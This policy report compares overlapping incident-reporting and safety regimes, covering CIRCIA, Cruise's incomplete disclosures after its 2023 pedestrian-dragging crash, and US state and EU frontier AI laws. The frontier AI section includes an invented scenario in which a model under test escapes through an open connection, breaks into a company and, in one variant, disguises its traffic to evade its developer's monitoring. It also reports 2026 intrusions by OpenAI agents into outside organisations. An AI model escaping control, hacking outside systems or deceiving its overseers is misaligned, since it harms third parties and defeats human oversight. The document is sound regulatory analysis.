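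Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form, which other organisations can use voluntarily. The form records intruders' behaviour in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a vocabulary security staff already know, so that analysts can more easily connect attacks on different victims. CISA did not say whether it would use this form for CIRCIA reports.

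Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Wider coordination has gone less well. GAO found in July 2026 that a forum where regulators had discussed consistent rules had been inactive since late 2024, and that DHS had not reported what became of its 2023 recommendations. ONCD, which is responsible for coordinating the work, had not answered GAO's questions.

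If the imaginary bank's federal regulator signs an agreement with CISA and asks for similar enough information, the bank can make one report and the government will pass it on. Otherwise, the bank will have to file two more reports that week under a law that Congress passed partly to reduce duplicate reporting.

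## Cruise: one robotaxi crash before several authorities

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, briefed four groups of officials within a day of a crash in San Francisco and telephoned another authority. Its employees explained that a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her in front of a Cruise car. They did not volunteer that the Cruise car had then dragged her about 20 feet.

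Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out how this happened. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm was investigating its own clients and did not interview any regulators.

### The crash and the technical fault

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal stopped in a traffic lane. A Nissan hit her at roughly 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car with no passengers was approaching. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at nearly 19 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

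Cruise later said its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a computer that reacted promptly to the first collision should have had time to stop. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless cars, argued in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

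What happened next is less disputed. The car's software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped only when its wheels began turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

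### What Cruise told each authority

At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message about the car's second movement in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials that morning. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

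Cruise nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video from the car's cameras and wait for questions. The table shows how this worked with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the city.

| Authority | 3 October | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Meeting at 10:30 a.m.; the video kept freezing. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. | Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 10 October, and included it on 3 November |
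| DMV | Meeting at 11:30 a.m.; the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played | Cruise sent the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m.; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, with a text that mentioned the car pulling over but not the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Meeting at 3:30 p.m.; the video played properly, and Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked | |

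A fourth meeting, with the mayor's office, also suffered from a poor connection and produced no questions about the dragging.

Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting remembered playing the full video, but one did not. The suspension order from the California DMV (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement only from another government agency. A check of Wood's computer did not establish which video he had played. Quinn Emanuel thought it was probably the full one, but considered the question irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging in words.

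The CPUC analyst who took the phone call swore that Cruise had not offered her the video. Another CPUC analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore the same, but she had dealt with Cruise only through a written data request. Internal Cruise messages give some support to the employee who said he had made the offer.

The omissions in the written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because a bad internet connection can't explain them. The rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging. Two lawyers and a communications director received his first draft, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. He then filed the 10-day report without a lawyer's review, writing that there were no updates. The 30-day report included the dragging only after GM pressed for it.

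Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It argued that a company hiding the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have given NHTSA the video on the same day. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the omission afterwards. According to second-hand accounts, one employee said after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is considerably more serious than the law firm's finding.

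### Poor leadership and an adversarial attitude

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Nobody was in charge of telling the authorities what had happened. Wood was the only employee who attended all four meetings, and two of the four employees who met the city departments had never seen the full video. The chief lawyer attended the DMV meeting but said he still didn't know about the dragging when he left.

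The company's own messages and notes show the hostility. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise's team prepared to question the agency's motives and call such investigations "punitive". A senior vice president thought a city transport official was only capable of looking for fault. Cruise had some reason to feel unfairly treated, since early news stories blamed its car and left out the Nissan. But its leaders became so intent on correcting those stories that they kept telling reporters, falsely, that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

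### The permit suspension and the fines

| Authority | What it oversees | Main action against Cruise | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Permits to test and deploy driverless cars in California | Suspended both driverless permits on 24 October 2023 | None |
| CPUC | Permits to carry passengers in California | Approved a settlement on 20 June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Vehicle defects, recalls and crash reports nationwide | Opened an investigation on 16 October 2023; agreed a consent order dated 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million |
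| Federal prosecutors | Federal crimes, including false records | Agreed in November 2024 to defer prosecution | $500,000 |

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld full details. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay more. Claims Journal (2024) described the final amount as the maximum, although the judge had also mentioned other sections of the law that might lead to a different figure. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) dates the approval to 20 June. NHTSA announced its own penalty on 30 September, according to Fortune (2024), but the Products Liability Law Reporter dates the order four days earlier. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were already investigating by January, according to another Fortune (2024) article.

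From 24 October the suspension barred Cruise from running driverless cars in California, although it could still test its cars with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left the department to decide when Cruise had done enough to apply again. Three days later Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. On 2 November it filed a recall of all 950 cars, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the October collision. In December it cut 24% of its staff.

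The suspension probably wasn't the only cause of the nationwide pause and the recall, because NHTSA's investigation had begun a week before the suspension. The fines can't have stopped any cars, because the first came almost eight months after Cruise had halted its driverless service. The three fines total about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Even after Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC, its permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

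The authorities also penalised Cruise for different things. All three fines were for what Cruise had told the authorities, not for dragging the woman. The DMV cited both the omission and the car's behaviour when it suspended Cruise's permits, and before restoring them it wanted an analysis of the cause and evidence that Cruise had tested its changes. In the multitask model, the fines mainly raise the reward for compliance work, while a suspension that ends only when the car is safer also raises the reward for improvement work. We can't tell whether the DMV would have suspended the permits if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

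Smaller penalties can still affect behaviour through their conditions. According to NHTSA, the consent order required Cruise to submit a plan for better crash reporting and to report its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations. These conditions could have helped the agency notice a dangerous pattern, but Cruise no longer had a driverless service to monitor when it accepted them.

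### Did having several authorities expose the omission?

The crash gives some support to the argument for redundancy. Cruise tried the same approach with every group of officials, but the video played clearly enough for them to ask about the second movement only at the city meeting. If Cruise had briefed a single regulator over Wood's faulty connection, that regulator might have kept believing that the car had stopped. NHTSA found the dragging by watching the file Cruise sent it, and the DMV heard about it from another agency. At Mid Staffordshire and West, by contrast, information often stayed with bodies that weren't expected to act on it.

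Redundancy worked here partly because the authorities could see raw evidence, whereas at Davis-Besse regulators had only the operator's incomplete account. Cruise's spoken account was also incomplete, but anyone who watched the video could see the car move again.

The press might have exposed the omission anyway. On 6 October *Forbes* published a claim by Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman. He had told the reporter this the day after the city departments watched the video, so he may have heard it from them, in which case the additional overseers also informed the public.

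The authorities were less well coordinated on whether the cars should have been carrying passengers. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney noted that the DMV and the CPUC had overlapping jurisdiction (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting driverless services expand, and was now asking it to reverse the expansion it had approved. The overlap had not ensured that either regulator would act on the city's concerns before the crash.

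### Did the authorities distract Cruise from the fault?

Dealing with so many officials did take up the time of people who understood the car. Wood, who had worked out from technical data that the car had moved, spent much of 3 October preparing videos and attending meetings. Ten days later he showed the DMV a nine-minute video he had made in response to its request, then learned that officials wanted the original 45 seconds.

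But other engineers kept working on the fault. They met at 7:45 and 10:35 a.m., and by shortly after noon they had a chart of the car's movements. At a meeting with senior leaders that afternoon, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Their judgement was understandable, because Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before this crash. But the company kept the fleet running for three more weeks, even though it knew that a car had driven on with a person underneath.

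The decision to keep driving therefore can't be blamed on engineers being too busy with regulators to find the problem. News coverage seems to have distracted Cruise's leaders more than the authorities did. The emergency group formed on the night of the crash soon focused almost entirely on correcting the story that Cruise's car had caused the crash, and the company disbanded the group within a day.

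Regulators' questions may even have pointed Cruise towards the fault. Before its first meeting, NHTSA asked whether the car or its remote operators could tell that someone was trapped underneath. To answer properly, Cruise had to examine the failure it needed to fix, so compliance may have made improvement easier in this case. The evidence is incomplete, though, because both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices from their reviews (Koopman, 2024).

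### What changed at Cruise, and the rules since

Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, along with much of the senior leadership, including Vogt. In February 2024 Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as its chief safety officer. Quinn Emanuel had recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every crash report together with a lawyer. It also recommended a smaller crisis team and a permanent group of lawyers, engineers and safety staff to deal with regulators.

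Most of these recommendations concern compliance work, since the firm's task was to investigate disclosure. Faster collection of evidence from the scene could also help engineers find faults. Koopman's suggestions deal with the driving. He thought Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety driver on board, or by making a car that had hit a pedestrian wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving.

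Cruise returned to some roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. The suspension had kept Cruise from operating driverless cars for more than a year, which probably hurt the business. But overlapping regulation alone doesn't explain the closure, because Cruise's competitor Waymo answered to the same authorities and continued to expand.

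In California in 2026, the DMV still issues permits to drive and the CPUC still issues permits to carry passengers. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* introduced new reports on collisions and on cars that stop in traffic. A 2024 state law lets police, from July 2026, issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must then pass the notice to the DMV.

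Since June 2025, the federal regulator, NHTSA, has given companies five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of the one day Cruise had. A longer deadline gives a company more time to find out what happened before it reports, although Cruise's employees knew about the dragging almost 11 hours before they filed their report.

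## The safety laws that frontier AI developers must meet at once

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A large one that sells in both the United States and the European Union has to describe its precautions, produce documents about risk and report serious incidents under several laws. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Cruise needed permits from two Californian agencies before its driverless cars could carry paying passengers, but frontier developers need no comparable permit to train or release a model in the United States or the European Union.

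Britain has no safety law specifically for frontier AI developers. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

### What each law requires

New York and Illinois took much of their wording from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

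A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside testing and the security of unreleased models, but the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions.

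With each new model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. About every three months it also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. And it must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses), and this results in death or injury
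- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from intruders and report serious incidents.

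Article 55 of the EU AI Act is brief, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed commitments on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, attributes such deadlines to the Act itself, but Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires only a report "without undue delay".

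| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Main documents | Notice to the Commission and technical documentation; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries on internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement |
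| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The four kinds listed above | Same four | Same four |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No yearly compliance audit; the Code calls for outside evaluation of some models | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
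| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Attorney general; the state emergency agency also receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
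| Start | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

In all three states, a developer also has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU can impose much larger penalties than the states. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, but at most $3 million in total for a first violation in each of the three states. State courts might count several violations, and New York and Illinois have higher penalties for later ones, but the total could reach $600 million only with 87 violations in each state.

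### Where the laws duplicate one another and where they might conflict

California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists the same ten topics for the framework. A developer can therefore publish one framework on its website for all three states. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, but the delay will matter little to companies that already publish one for California.

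Documents that go to officials create more duplication. A developer sends its quarterly summary to three state offices, or 12 submissions a year. New York and Illinois also require separate statements about a developer's owners and contacts, and charge large developers for the cost of running each law. A developer could have to report a single incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the New York office, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general. But all three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so the second report should take much less time than the first. The definition of an incident is also almost the same in each state, whereas a bank reporting an intrusion has to apply several definitions.

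The duplication could grow because the RAISE Act's revised text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the New York office add reporting requirements by rule. But some differences between the laws are smaller than lawyers' summaries suggest. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. New York has no such provisions.

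All three states require developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises to test every model for hacking skill and then skips a test can owe a penalty in each state. If it uses the same framework in Europe, California may also be able to enforce a promise the developer made to satisfy the European Commission. Its lawyers could respond by writing fewer or vaguer promises, or by keeping a separate European framework.

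None of the laws clearly requires something that another forbids, which is the strict sense of conflict that GAO used in 1981. Secret government work comes closest to creating such a conflict. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, but the New York and Illinois laws have no such exception. Those two laws allow developers to black out sensitive details in published documents, but do not expressly allow it in incident reports. If a military contract forbade a developer to mention an incident that New York required it to report, the developer might be unable to obey both. Federal law on classified information would probably override New York's law, but an ordinary confidentiality clause might not.

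### One intrusion under four laws

Suppose a developer in San Francisco earns $2 billion a year, has signed the EU Code and has engineers in New York who help build its models. In January 2027 it is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model that exceeds every threshold. The model is supposed to break into a practice machine, but someone has left an internet connection open. The model uses it to reach a parcel company, guesses a password and copies customers' details, including those of some Europeans. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs the parcel company $400,000. The developer's engineers know all this by 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January. This example is invented, but real models did enter outside companies' systems in 2026.

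The developer probably doesn't have to report the intrusion to any of the three states. Nobody touched the model's weights. The developer did lose control of the model, but this must be reported only if someone dies or is injured. The damage is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The model didn't deceive its developer, because it used a connection that was open.

If the model disguised its traffic as a software update so that the developer's monitoring system wouldn't stop it, this could be the fourth kind of incident. The exception for tests wouldn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that can hide an attack from its own developer seems to meet that condition, but the developer makes the first judgement and has reasons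 to decide otherwise.

The developer's duties in Europe are harder to assess because it hasn't released the model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks that arise from developing a model. The Commission would have a stronger case for applying the Act if this model were a new version of one already on sale in Europe.

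If the Act applies, the developer has to report the intrusion only if it is serious. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the harms that count. $400,000 may be too little to be serious harm to property, but copying Europeans' personal details could breach EU law that protects their fundamental rights. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on a separate reporting duty, in Article 73, for high-risk AI systems such as those that select job applicants. It doesn't cover reports under Article 55, so it wouldn't help this developer.

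The table adds a third version, in which the model enters a hospital's network instead, stops some equipment and injures a patient. The last column assumes that the Act covers the unreleased model.

| What happened | California | New York and Illinois | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used an open connection and nobody was hurt | No report | No report | Saturday 16 January, if the breach is serious |
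| It also hid its traffic from the developer | Tuesday 26 January | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Saturday 16 January, if the breach is serious |
| It stopped hospital equipment and injured a patient | Tuesday 26 January | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Wednesday 13 January, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

In the hospital version, if other patients were still in danger, the developer would have to tell a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Read literally, though, the state laws are flawed because their 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and losing control of a model counts as one only after it has injured somebody. If the equipment had stopped and a patient were in danger but still unharmed, the developer might not have to warn anyone unless the model had also deceived them.

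New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It covers this model because of the New York engineers. Without them, coverage might depend on whether a model "operates" in New York when it breaks into a computer there.

State officials could still learn about the first version of the intrusion. The developer might reassess the risk of using the model internally and mention the intrusion in its next quarterly summary. In California and Illinois, an employee who works on these risks could go to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. A frontier developer could also face a civil penalty in all three states if it made a false public statement about catastrophic risk, similar to Cruise's false claim to reporters that its car had stopped at once.

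### What the laws leave out

Almost all the near misses that officials could learn from fall outside the states' definition of an incident. If a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to tell California until the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. By then the thief might have passed the model to people nobody could trace. The EU Code covers more, because stolen weights can count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

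None of the four laws requires the developer to tell the parcel company that a model has been in its network. That warning seems the most useful one, since the company could change the password the same day. The company might still hear from the developer, or from an official who received a report, but these laws don't guarantee it.

Any company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. But under all three state laws, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. A start-up that trained a frontier model and earned $400 million would have to report incidents but would not face those penalties if it failed to do so.

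The state laws also set no minimum level of safety. They let a state punish a company for violating its own safety framework, but a risky release that the framework allows is not a violation. In Europe, the Commission has more grounds to object because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks as well as describe their precautions. A company there can still release a model without waiting for approval.

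### Equivalence clauses

All three state laws have a clause that could reduce duplicate work. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and following it counts as meeting California's reporting rules. A developer that breaks the federal standard after making this declaration also breaks California's law.

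New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send the state a copy of every federal report when they file it. Developers avoid writing a second report, and New York's officials lose no information. In Illinois, meeting an equivalent federal standard can satisfy the whole Act, not only the incident-reporting rules, but the standard must also require comparable independent audits.

These clauses save developers no work until a federal standard qualifies. Congress may not have to write that standard, since an agency's guidance could be enough. The clauses also don't apply between states or to Europe. A developer that reports an incident to Illinois within three days must still report it to California, which allows 15 days. Lawmakers could fix this by letting a report filed in one jurisdiction count in the others, or by creating a single reporting point like the one proposed in Europe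 for cybersecurity.

### Auditors, private assessors and the White House accord

Illinois's largest addition to California's model is its audit requirement. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor receives all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

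An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which outsiders would struggle to find out. But the audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related documents, not the separate section on reporting incidents. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible, just as auditors in Norwegian shipping don't judge the quality of a company's safety system. A good AI auditor may go further when assessing a developer's internal controls, which the audit report must describe in detail.

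An early version of SB 813, a California bill, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorney general would consider the qualifications of an applicant's staff and the quality of its plan for preventing injury and property damage. Developers would have a strong reason to seek certification, because it would give them some protection in lawsuits. But they might choose the most lenient certifier, much as Countrywide moved to another bank regulator. The main safeguard is the attorney general's choice of organisations.

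AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by them. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not set up a register, so developers will have to decide who is competent, at least at first.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It doesn't replace any state duty, but a company that copied the accord's promises into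 its own safety framework would make them enforceable in the states.

### Does federal law override the states?

By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden these state laws. The main attempts to override them were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but other steps under the order had stalled by spring, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

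In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would override some conflicting state AI laws, such as one in Colorado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such power. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over Colorado's law, and the case might have let the courts decide how far federal power reaches, but the state replaced the law before any ruling.

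Congress could override state AI laws, and the White House wants it to. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House's March framework proposed barring states from regulating AI development but letting them keep general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. All three frontier laws regulate development, so such a rule would probably remove most of the duties they impose. But the Senate had earlier rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

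A federal law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is twice as many audits as Illinois requires. But the auditing and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

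Supporters of a single national law argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, said at a debate in December that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers also mentioned online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Those two requirements come close to a real conflict. Others at a Washington event in May worried that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies down in international competition.

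These arguments apply better to AI regulation in general than to the three frontier laws, which use nearly the same definitions and reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The reporting deadlines differ, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, counts New York's law as another unique state standard for reasons like this. But a company that can report to Illinois in 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. The arguments would be stronger if another 20 states passed laws and stopped copying one another.

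On the other side, Pritzker said in remarks carried by the Springfield Business Journal that Illinois had acted because Congress and the president would not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December debate that states could try different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but thought a three-year ban on state rules was far too long for a technology that changes so quickly. EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws.

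Butler's point is strong for these three laws because their duties overlap so much. But that overlap weakens Fiefia's point, since states that copy one another don't try many approaches. The Illinois audits are the main exception, and an immediate federal ban would stop them before the first one takes place.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which makes a complete override of state laws less likely. Obernolte and Trahan had also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trump could still veto the rewritten bill.

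Under Trahan's approach, called "floor preemption", a federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. If Congress required two confidential audits a year, someone would have to decide whether Illinois's single audit with a published report was weaker or stronger.

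## How AI developers' safety work responds to several overseers

The frontier AI laws let each developer write its own safety framework. A developer can use one framework for every authority or keep several, and the choice affects which of its promises a government can enforce. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have chosen differently. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of several outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government agency. OpenAI's response to these two intrusions is some of the best evidence on why a developer reports a danger and what it changes afterwards.

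### One framework or several

Anthropic already had a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote a separate document for California. It published the document on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The document explains how Anthropic assesses the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

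Because Anthropic has two documents, it can change its voluntary policy without changing the one it wrote for the state. It changed the voluntary policy two months later. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that version 3 dropped a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

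In December, Anthropic said that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). The law makes this harder to do quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer can still lower its standards. A Future of Life Institute index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A company that expects a promise to become enforceable has a reason to weaken it first, though competition between developers is at least as likely an explanation.

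OpenAI used one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, for both California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the European duties and an American one for the Californian duties. In its European part, the framework promises that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether a model's safety report needs updating. Labelling this promise as European may have made it harder for California to enforce.

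The framework also describes a plan for investigating and reporting incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about such a plan at OpenAI, so the new laws may have led the company to write one down.

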